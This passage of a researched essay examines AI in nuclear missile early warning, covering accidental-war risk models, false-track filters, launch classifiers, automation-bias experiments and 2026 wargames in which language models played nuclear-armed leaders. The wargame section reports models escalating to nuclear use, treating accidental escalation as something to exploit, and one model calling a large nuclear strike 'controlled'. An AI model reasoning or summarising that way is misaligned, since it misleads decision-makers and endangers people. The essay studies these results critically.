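The paper's middle value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. Its most likely decision time is 11 minutes for a Russian leader who faces an apparent attack by land-based missiles and waits for data from two kinds of sensor. About 4 per cent of false alarms would last longer than that. If AI halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, only about 0.2 per cent would, a more than twentyfold reduction that would outweigh a large rise in trust.

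Faster software does not provide this benefit when there is no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues put Russia's most likely decision time at effectively zero for missiles launched from a nearby submarine, the kind of attack that the 1995 alarm resembled.

### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to put real numbers into calculations like these. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) reached the most alarming result. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, it concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

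Rough arithmetic shows how such a figure can arise. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. If one in thirty lasted longer than the time available for a decision, there would be an even chance of at least one such alarm. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. If only threat assessment conferences count, and there are two a year, the chance that at least one falls within the 30 days is about 15 per cent.

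Marsh had made that objection in 1985 to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation if one lasted too long. Marsh thought that the number of conferences had grown because of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling one, and that the model left out the people who check each step. Marsh still found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack. Wallace doubted the value of human checks, saying in an interview with Banner (1986), in *Untrustworthy PALS*, that a person with only a minute to decide would perform no better than a computer.

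Barrett and colleagues published a fuller model in 2013, built on a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. In its simplest branch, a serious false alarm occurs, officers pass it to the president, and the president decides to launch. They multiplied the rate of such alarms by the probabilities of the later steps, which is Podvig's formula with an extra stage. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges listed in the article and its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

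| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences a year | 0 or 2 | NORAD's figures for 1977–83 |
| Chance that a US-Russian crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Roughly one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
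| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |

Their average result was a 2 per cent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the runs fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

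They offered two checks on these figures. First, no such war had happened in the 37 years their model covers. This rules out very little, since at a risk of 2 per cent a year there was a 47 per cent chance of getting through those years without one. Second, their median is close to the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence has about a 1 per cent chance a year of failing from all causes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from Hellman. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman acknowledges that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

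Barrett and colleagues had little evidence for how likely a leader is to launch when explicitly considering a nuclear response because of a false alarm. They counted only one such case, the 1995 rocket. They began by treating all probabilities of launch as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two, and lowered that to one in three because Yeltsin did not launch. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, the incident was less dangerous than they assumed, but the case drops out and their estimate of this probability goes back up to one in two.

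The same method affects the model's results for better warning. When the researchers reduced the rate of false alarms, the risk fell by a smaller proportion. The model uses the number of past alarms that officers stopped to estimate how often they pass one up to the president. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers stop them, so the estimated chance that one gets through goes up. The smaller fall in risk resembles Podvig's effect of trust, but the cause is different, because nobody in the model trusts the system more than before.

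Barrett and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and advised readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on specific values. Some trends are fairly robust. In their model, for example, moving both countries' submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because it lengthened the shortest decision times. But the inputs are largely guesses, and the one that matters most for AI, how readily a leader would believe a machine's warning, is among the least certain. Even the figures on false alarms are more than forty years old, and as of 2013 NORAD had released no new ones since the mid-1980s.

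## What AI missile-warning software does, and how it might have read the 1995 rocket

The US Space Force has tested software that cut false missile tracks by a factor of five. Crews would use it early in the warning process, when they are sorting thousands of satellite detections and no one has yet raised the possibility of an attack. Other projects are meant for later stages, and the Pentagon now wants one program to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data and issue an alert within seconds.

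### Removing false tracks

Software joins a series of detections into a track, which is the path of one moving object. Space Force crews deal with more than 6,500 possible missile events a month and see some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Together the figures imply only about five real events a month, which seems low for a period when Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, so the two numbers may not count the same things.

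In 2022 a team under Anita McCorvey, who was in charge of keeping the warning satellites' systems running, won an internal competition with a plan to use machine learning to remove most of the false tracks. The defence company Northrop Grumman wrote the software, which learns from archived tracks already known to be real or false. It then compares dozens of features of each new track, including speed and altitude, with what it has learned.

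In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80 per cent of the false tracks and none of the real ones. Reim also reported 80 per cent in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, while Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives 70 per cent.

The perfect score on real tracks is limited evidence, because the trial would have included only about 83 of them if they appeared in the usual proportion. Software that missed 3 per cent of real launches would have an 8 per cent chance of catching all 83. The engineers may have added extra real tracks, which would make the result stronger, but Sodders does not give the proportion.

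Northrop Grumman and its customer also seem to describe different things. McCorvey wanted to reduce the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the software would still show a doubtful track to a person, who would decide. If operators still see every rejected track, the software saves them less work. If they don't, no one can question the software when it wrongly rejects a real missile.

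The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations in early 2025, but there seems to be no public announcement that it did. In a November 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi still wrote about what the software could do "if successful".

AI has also reached the warning system through software that processes satellite data. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new program of this kind, called FORGE. Its maker, SciTec (2025), wrote that FORGE uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and can detect fainter missiles sooner. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that uses FORGE, confirmed the date and described gains in speed and accuracy, but did not mention AI.

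The change came sooner than some specialists expected. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought risk-averse government agencies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning, especially for nuclear operations.

FORGE may also give the false-track filter more to remove. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and SciTec advertises greater sensitivity. The Space Force is buying both FORGE and the filter, and outsiders can't tell whether crews will end up with fewer alarms. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the service had retired the last two satellites of its oldest type as it prepared to field a new generation. A filter trained on archived data from the present satellites will probably need new examples when the new ones take over.

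### Signatures, faulty sensors and the five-second alert

Agahi describes two other uses of AI in early warning. Software could compare the pattern of heat from a suspected launch's exhaust, called its infrared signature, with the signatures of known missiles. It could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken sensor.

Engineers have long worked on signatures. Resch's *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* describes a neural network for picking out a warhead from the debris around it in space. The network used changes in each object's infrared signal over several seconds and found the warhead in 97 per cent of cases, though all the signals were simulated. Signature matching would have been little use to Russia in 1995, because its main warning satellites did not watch the Norwegian Sea.

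A fault detector would have been useful in 1980, when a failed chip made American screens show missiles that weren't there. In 1995 it could have done harm, because the radar at Olenegorsk was working. The software would have reported no fault, and an officer could easily have taken that as support for the alarm. Something similar happened in October 1979, when NORAD kept repeating its "high confidence in the system" while its radar accurately tracked a spent rocket body.

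The most ambitious project is the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose software for it. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software must combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports. It should then produce alerts with confidence scores, which people would check or which would feed directly into automated processes. It must display a result within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

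Such speed matters to a crew that has to choose which interceptor to fire, and Peck describes the project mainly as an aid to missile defence. Faster software would have helped little in 1995, because the radar had to track the rocket for a minute or two after its motors stopped before anyone could predict the landing point well.

The contractors must show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing tools. Peck mentions no test of calibration, although the software is supposed to attach a confidence score to every alert.

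The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, reports that AI is also entering systems that try to predict a launch before it happens, so that a government could sabotage or strike the missile on the ground. A mistaken prediction would be harder to expose than the 1995 alarm, because officers would have no object in flight to track until it came down.

### How a launch classifier learns

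Most threat classifiers learn from examples. Engineers give the program data on flights whose type they know, and it finds what distinguishes one type from another. They then test it on flights they held back.

Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, shows the steps on a small scale. The data came from the altitude and speed displayed second by second in public webcasts of 122 space launches by three companies. Given a stretch of an unknown flight, the program searches the archive for the most similar stretches. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one curve in time until it fits the other as closely as possible, so two rockets that do the same thing at different rates still match. The three best matches then vote on the type, and votes for rarer types carry more weight.

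To test the program, Dichter removed one launch from the archive, cut out a piece of it lasting up to 30 seconds and had the program classify it. Over 100,000 repetitions, it got the rocket's company wrong about 12 per cent of the time, and the kind of orbit about as often. It correctly identified about 60 per cent of the rockets bound beyond low orbit from a single reading, and about 73 per cent from 30 seconds of readings. Dichter blamed most of the errors on the small archive. It held no launches similar to a rocket on an unusual path, so the program matched that rocket to less similar ones.

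The program did best on suborbital rockets, which fall back to Earth. It recognised 98 per cent of them from one reading and all of them after 20 seconds, but the archive held only nine such launches. Identifying the 1995 rocket as suborbital would not have helped, since nuclear missiles and sounding rockets are both suborbital.

A larger test, in *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles* (López García, 2026), used about 22,500 simulated flights of ballistic missiles, anti-satellite rockets and orbital launchers. The classifier compared each rocket's speed, angle of climb and acceleration with those of the simulated flights at the same altitude. Accuracy fell as the rockets approached 100 kilometres, where the three types behave most alike, and recovered higher up. The Olenegorsk radar probably first detected the Norwegian rocket at around 95 kilometres, close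 to where the classifier was least accurate.

López García then had the program combine its results over the whole climb instead of judging each moment alone. This brought the score to 100 per cent at several altitudes, and the program's only remaining errors were confusing missiles with anti-satellite rockets. Realistic errors in the satellite measurements lowered accuracy again, mostly early in the flight, because the program had to calculate speed and acceleration from a series of estimated positions, which magnifies small errors.

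Classifiers also make errors in tests on other data. In *Missile trajectory prediction method based on LSTM and 1DCNN* (2023), Song and Xu trained three neural networks to sort missile flights into ballistic, semi-ballistic and lifting ones, which use the air to glide. The networks correctly classified 71.8, 76.4 and 84.8 per cent of the flights held back for testing. In *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch* (2020), Eckert added simulated radar noise to see which methods still worked. *A Machine Learning Approach to Classify Hypersonic Vehicle Trajectories* (2021) found, as Dichter did, that accuracy rises as the flight goes on.

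None of these projects had a category for research rockets, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often such software would mistake one for a missile. The figures also apply only to flights like those in the archive, and the rocket of 25 January 1995 was unlike anything Andøya had launched before.

### Three systems and the 1995 rocket

Nobody has published a test of such software on the 1995 flight, and Russia has not released the radar track. The outputs below are inferred from the reconstructed flight and are not findings.

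Two minutes after liftoff, the rocket was roughly 250 kilometres up and its motors had probably just stopped. The radar had been tracking it for a minute at most. At five minutes, the rocket was about 900 kilometres up. At ten minutes, it was approaching Svalbard and near the top of its flight, at around 1,400 kilometres.

| System | Two minutes | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with flight data only | "Ballistic missile", perhaps with a middling score | "Ballistic missile", with a higher score | "Ballistic missile", almost certain |
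| Classifier that also reads launch notices and past launches | Possible match with a notified launch | Strong match, with a landing point inside the notified area | The same, with more certainty |
| Language model that drafts the summary | "Possible missile launch from northern Norway" | Depends on whether it has the notice | A harmless landing predicted, perhaps still with a "missile" label |

#### Flight data only

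This classifier can only choose from its list of categories, so if the list contains only missiles, anti-satellite rockets and orbital launchers, every available answer is wrong. The estimated speeds imply that the rocket was climbing at about 70 degrees above the horizontal when its motors stopped. A missile that covered the same distance with the least energy would climb at about 40 degrees. A classifier that gave weight to the angle might therefore have chosen "anti-satellite weapon". That label would not have reassured Moscow, since an attack on satellites could be the start of a war. The steep climb also fits a precursor strike.

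The score would probably rise during the flight even though the label was wrong. López García's program multiplies the probabilities from successive readings, which works well if the true type is on its list. Suppose it is not, and each reading favours "missile" over the next most likely type by 60 to 40. After ten readings, one a second, the program would give "missile" a probability of 98 per cent. That confidence would be unjustified, because readings of the same flight are not independent pieces of evidence.

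This classifier could have helped if its archive had included large research rockets, or if its designers had allowed it to answer "unknown". Predicting where the rocket would land would have been more useful than labeling it "research rocket" or "unknown", and requires only the laws of motion. Russian software probably made such predictions in 1995.

#### Flight data, notices and past launches

The second system could compare the radar track with the Norwegian notice. The rocket took off at 7.24 a.m. local time, on a day and at an hour that the notice covered. Two minutes after launch, that match would be about the only evidence the software had. The motors had been burning for most of the flight, so the software could trace the path back to the ground only roughly, and might not have been able to tell whether the rocket came from the range or from a submarine off the coast.

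By five minutes into the flight, the software could have run a much stronger test by comparing the rocket's predicted landing point with the area Norway had announced. The radar had by then tracked the rocket in free flight for about three minutes, long enough to predict the landing point to within some tens of kilometres. A match would have been very good evidence of a research rocket, though it would not have ruled out a precursor strike.

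This rocket was much faster than earlier ones from the range, so software trained on those launches might have wrongly rated it a poorer match for the launch notice. The software would also have needed a table of what each type of rocket can do, so that it could predict a height of about 1,500 kilometres from the words "Black Brant XII" in the notice.

This would have worked only if the notice had reached the software. A classifier at the radar station could not have read a letter that never left the Russian foreign ministry. But Norway had also posted a notice on the international aviation network, which software could read directly. With a feed from that network, software might have identified the rocket as harmless about five minutes into the flight. Matching the rocket to the notice requires only comparing dates and coordinates, which doesn't need machine learning.

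#### A language model that writes the summary

The third system receives the classifier's output, messages from the radar crew and any relevant documents, and drafts a few lines for senior officers. Its draft could be no more accurate than these sources. If the classifier had sent "ballistic missile, 98 per cent", the model would very likely have repeated it in fluent prose, and the officers would not have seen how few categories the classifier had to choose from. The radar crew had reported that they did not know what type of missile it was or where it was going, and a short summary might easily have left out both points. Russian officers had written a great deal about precursor strikes, so a model trained on military documents might also have suggested one unprompted.

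The Norwegian notice was ordinary diplomatic prose with coordinates in it. A current language model could find such a letter among thousands of others, extract the coordinates and compare them with the radar track, which no classifier can do. Somebody would have had to connect the foreign ministry's mail to the warning system, and security officers would have good reasons to resist that. The designers would also have to make the model list what is still unknown, include any evidence against an attack and link each statement to its source.

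This system would be hard to test on the real case because current language models have almost certainly read about the Norwegian rocket. A model that recognised the flight as harmless might only be remembering the story. A fair test would need invented launches with the same features.

By most accounts, Russian officers stopped worrying after about ten minutes. The system with the notice might therefore have halved the length of the alert. The classifier without it would have made little difference, or would have made the officers slower to dismiss the alarm if they trusted its rising score.

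### What engineers cannot train on

Nobody has carried out a nuclear missile attack on another nuclear state, so the archives hold only test flights, space launches and conventional missiles. Engineers have to simulate a nuclear attack, and their simulations reflect what they expect an enemy to do. The mass attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was one such simulation. A classifier trained on NORAD's scenarios would have recognised it as an attack, but officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing.

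Harmless rockets that resemble missiles are rare too, and each tends to be unusual in its own way. Stengel told C4ISRNET that Northrop Grumman adds new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. Training data on research rockets, failed space launches and falling debris would have been just as useful in 1995. An "unknown" category would cover the rest, but would send more cases back to the officers.

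Engineers also have no real cases with which to check the software's calibration for nuclear attacks. To find out whether a score of 90 per cent is accurate to within a few points, they need about a hundred cases that received that score. They could probably collect these only for ordinary missile launches. The software might therefore be well calibrated for battlefield missiles but far too confident about a nuclear attack, the one event that could lead a president to launch.

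An enemy could also deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues write that an attacker can craft data that a neural network misreads with high confidence, a weakness for which they knew of no solution in 2019, or corrupt the training data so that the software learns the wrong lesson. An enemy who learned which tracks the false-track filter rejects would know how to disguise a missile so that it escaped notice, and could also use that knowledge to trigger false alarms until crews stopped taking the system seriously.

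Even a perfect identification of the rocket might not show whether it was a threat. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging the threat depends on political and military circumstances the software may not know. In January 1995 the most reassuring fact was that Russia and the United States were on good terms, which radar cannot measure.

### "Flash" or "launch"

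In September 1983 a siren went off in Petrov's control centre and a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", Horowitz and colleagues write. The satellite had detected only a bright source of infrared light near an American missile base, and the software had classified it as a missile launch before Petrov saw the screen.

One remedy is to show on the screen what the sensor measured and let people draw the conclusion. In 1983, the screen would have shown "flash". The same rule gives different results for other alarms.

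| Alarm | What the equipment had registered | What officers saw or reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | An object falling towards the Pacific off Oregon | A submarine-launched missile |
| June 1980 | Digits in a test message, with nothing on the sensors | Up to 2,020 land-based missiles |
| September 1983 | Bright infrared light | "Launch", "missile strike" |
| January 1995 | A large object climbing fast from the direction of northern Norway | A ballistic missile |

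The word "launch" would have been accurate in 1995, since a rocket was launched, but "ballistic missile" was wrong. The rule therefore has to cover what the object is as well as whether it exists. The rule would not have helped in June 1980, when the equipment displayed numbers that no sensor had measured.

Probability theory offers a good argument for the rule. No sensor can measure how likely an attack is, so a screen that displays "missile strike" already contains an assumption about that. Officers who then add their own judgement of the political situation have to guess what the assumption was. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, studied Airbus and Boeing aircraft and found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

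The word "confidence" needs the same care, because it can mean confidence that the sensor works, that the object is a missile or that an attack has begun. In October 1979, NORAD's officers were confident that the sensor was working, but the people on the telephone could easily have thought they meant an attack had begun. According to War on the Rocks, American procedure brings the president into the discussion when a warning has "medium or high confidence". If software supplied that rating, its designers would in effect choose how often the president was brought in. They could avoid part of the problem by showing separate figures for the sensor and the object, and none for an attack.

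Neutral wording takes time to interpret, though, and the warning system has to be useful in a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that the siren and the red screen are needed to get an operator's attention. An officer who sees "flash" must work out what it means, and may do so more slowly or less consistently than the software. A president with eight minutes can't make much of an infrared reading, so somebody has to turn the measurements into a conclusion first. Neutral screens only ensure that a person who can explain the reasoning does this. A crew under pressure might also report "launch" every time it saw "flash", as the radar operators of 1995 may have done when they followed their drills.

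### The optimists' case

Supporters of AI in early warning can argue that computers have been assessing missile alarms since the Cold War, so the choice is between old software and better software. The old software produced the alarm of 1983. Rule-based programs do only what their rules provide for, and Horowitz and colleagues write that they often perform poorly in new situations. They also see no reason why well-chosen uses of automation could not improve safety in nuclear operations, as automation has in nuclear power plants and airliners.

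The workload is also a strong argument for using AI as a filter. Crews face more than 6,500 events a month, too many to give each one full attention, and most are worthless. A filter that removes four out of five leaves about 1,300. Data is much less of a problem for this task because the archive of false tracks is enormous and grows every day.

Faster sorting may also give leaders more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could give them longer to decide and to de-escalate, although false positives could raise the risk. The extra time would most help countries with short warning times, such as Russia. But Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation.

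The radar operators of 1995 also had reason to fear blame, and that fear would not affect software. Optimists would also like software to provide scepticism like Petrov's on every shift. They can add that the failure in 1995 was probably one of communication, since one office had the launch notice and another had the radar track, and the new systems are meant to combine scattered information.

War on the Rocks suggests that future AI should be able to make the case against launching when everyone else fears an attack. It cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the American system leaves leaders little to do except approve what the sensors report. In 1995, such a program could have pointed out that there was only one rocket, that it was heading away from Russia, that satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, and that there was no crisis.

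The optimists' case is strongest for sorting tracks and matching them with notices, where engineers have thousands of examples or need only simple rules. It is weaker for anything that rates the likelihood of an attack. The program that generates arguments against launching falls between the two. Engineers could test it on every recorded false alarm, but they have no data from a real attack to check that it would stop generating those arguments during one.

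## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated warning decisions

Engineers have no recordings of a nuclear attack to test warning software on, but researchers can simulate an attack and observe how people respond. They have asked volunteers to act as the American president, given survey respondents a machine's advice on identifying aircraft, and had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None of these experiments required a trained officer to judge a single unexpected object, as the Russian radar crew had to in 1995, so each covers only part of the problem.

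### Acting as president

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation of a missile alarm, named after the card that carries the American president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, designed it with Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Each participant takes the oath as president and then learns that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people. The incoming missiles will destroy any American land-based missiles still in their silos, so the simulation tests launch on warning. It ends when a military aide shows the launch codes.

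Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington took part between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the introduction to an interview with Weiner, that about two-thirds of participants launched, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. While the study was still new, Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond", according to a Guardian report reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. The two accounts differ, perhaps because they cover different groups of participants. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can count the decisions themselves.

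Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike may not weigh costs and benefits the way American policy assumes. Weiner told Riles that people under this pressure fall back on the language and habits of the institution, and try to protect missiles rather than lives.

Two-thirds is twice what Barrett and colleagues assumed for calm times. Using it in their model would raise the average risk from about 2 per cent a year to about 3.

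But a warning of attack is far more likely to be real in the simulation than in real life. Someone who puts on a headset to act as president in a nuclear crisis has good reason to expect that the attack in the story is real, and loses nothing by launching. The nearest real event, the mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s, suggests that people are more reluctant in practice. Only one command centre obeyed the order, although going on alert is a much smaller step than launching.

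The list of options also affects what people choose. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose "no launch" when it is an explicit option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. By the Guardian's account, the people in the simulation had three options, and doing nothing was apparently not one of them. The available options may therefore have influenced some of the launches more than the warning did.

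Whoever designs software that drafts a president's options will therefore influence the choice, even if every figure in the draft is accurate. Slovic and colleagues recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. This remedy is easy to adopt, has some experimental support, and works equally well in a printed document.

### Taking a machine's advice

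The task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is closer to a duty officer's job. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with some or all of the features hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing.

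Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was right or wrong at random and there were two possible answers, so it contradicted participants only about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they switched in a little under half of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

Much of this was reasonable. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing. They had little to lose by following advice, and they had no way of knowing that half of it was wrong. Automation bias involves disregarding other evidence, and these participants had almost no other evidence to disregard. The experiment therefore measures reliance on advice better than it measures automation bias. A radar officer with a launch notice would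 have evidence to weigh against the advice.

When the adviser had been extensively tested, participants followed the human more often than the AI, so the results do not show that people always defer more to machines than to other people. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often. People seem more willing to trust an unfinished program than a half-trained analyst, which is a reason for crews to be careful when they try out new warning software.

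Horowitz and Kahn's figures are also relevant to Podvig's worry about trust in better warning systems. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the share of changed answers by about 1.7 percentage points, or less than a tenth of the usual rate, which is far smaller than the tenfold rise in belief that would cancel out a tenfold cut in false alarms. But participants read only one sentence about the AI's testing, whereas Podvig was worried about officers who had watched a system perform well for years.

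#### Training, labels and explanations

The survey suggests that a little training, an obvious remedy for automation bias, could make it worse. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent among people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could change them from wary to overconfident.

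The fall at the highest scores is less certain than the rise because few participants scored that high. Only 25 of about 9,000 got both questions in the AI quiz completely right. People with high scores may have rejected good advice along with bad, so a lower rate of switching is not an improvement in itself. The figures are from 2023 or earlier, and many more people have used AI since then, so the public has probably moved along this curve.

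Each extra correct answer in the practice rounds lowered the chance of people switching answers on the AI's advice by only about one percentage point, while harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. People therefore relied on the AI more when they had trouble seeing, which is also when a classifier is most likely to be wrong.

Telling participants that the AI was still in testing, a crude way of stating uncertainty, reduced switching by less than two points. A permanent on-screen notice that the software can make mistakes would probably do no more. A separate confidence score for each object might do better, because the officer could see which answers to doubt, but Horowitz and Kahn did not vary that. They did not vary explanations either. An explanation helps if the officer can check it against something else, such as the radar track, but may do harm if it only makes a wrong answer more convincing.

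### Language models as heads of state

The idea of software that advises on nuclear war is older than language models. Horowitz and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, Soviet leaders had the KGB develop VRYAN, a program meant to compare Soviet and American strength and indicate when the Soviet Union needed to strike first. Researchers can now describe a crisis to a language model and ask for its next move.

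The first such studies appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues gave both models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in the second study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and made decisions that depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the finding in a weaker form, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The models in both studies are now several generations old.

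Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a larger simulation in early 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played a national leader in a crisis between two nuclear powers. In each turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

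| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models could become less aggressive, but none of them, in any game, chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

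GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. This result has the most bearing on early warning, because every missile alarm has a deadline. An advisory model that engineers had tested on open-ended questions might recommend something very different when the prompt said that twelve minutes remained. For this reason, Payne recommends testing models with and without time limits. He acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

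#### Accidents in the games

One rule of the simulation resembles the problem of 1995. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The player knew this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Payne wanted to see whether the models could recognise accidents and communicate about them, but much of the reasoning he quotes is about exploiting accidents. After one accident, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. A player that expects to gain from a misunderstanding has less reason to clear it up than Norway had to explain its rocket.

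Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars, when the program raised a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that they happened only after a game had reached the nuclear part of the scale. Real accidents can also make a side look weaker or have no effect. The rule therefore inflates the number of wars, though not the number of times models deliberately chose to use nuclear weapons.

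In its reasoning before one of these wars, GPT-5.2 described its plan as "controlled" and limited to military targets, although the plan was a large set of nuclear strikes. A president who read only a summary in that tone could easily underestimate what the plan involved.

#### How much the games show

The models were partly following their instructions. Payne gave the leaders temperaments, including one that was risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Models repeatedly cited these lines when they escalated. Every game also had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A person playing the same role in a board game might behave similarly, so high rates of nuclear use are weak evidence about what a model would advise a real government.

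The samples are small too. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models and two of its six games with deadlines, so a few different results would change the findings. Payne ran all the games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether prompts in other languages, such as Japanese, make models more restrained. If they do, a model's advice in a crisis could depend on which ally's staff wrote the prompt.

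OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since, and these could be more cautious or less. There is some evidence that a company's models keep their tendencies from one version to the next. In a 2025 study of about 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible, and Payne sees close parallels in the nuclear games. But he suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward certain answers, and companies can change that training with every release. Payne has published the code, so anyone can run the same games with a current model.

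None of these models was advising a person. In the slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) lists several meanings of "human in the loop" and asks how meaningful the phrase is if a president learns about a crisis only from "screens driven by GPT". An experiment on that question would need human participants who get their information from an AI system.

### Can AI magnify human weaknesses?

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security, argue that AI could cause a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), starts from two weaknesses in human judgement. People's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, which psychologists call psychic numbing.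 People also fix on an immediate goal, such as saving their own troops, and lose sight of larger but more remote consequences. Slovic and Lin argue that AI makes both worse by delivering reports, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them. Some will be false, and others accurate but lacking context.

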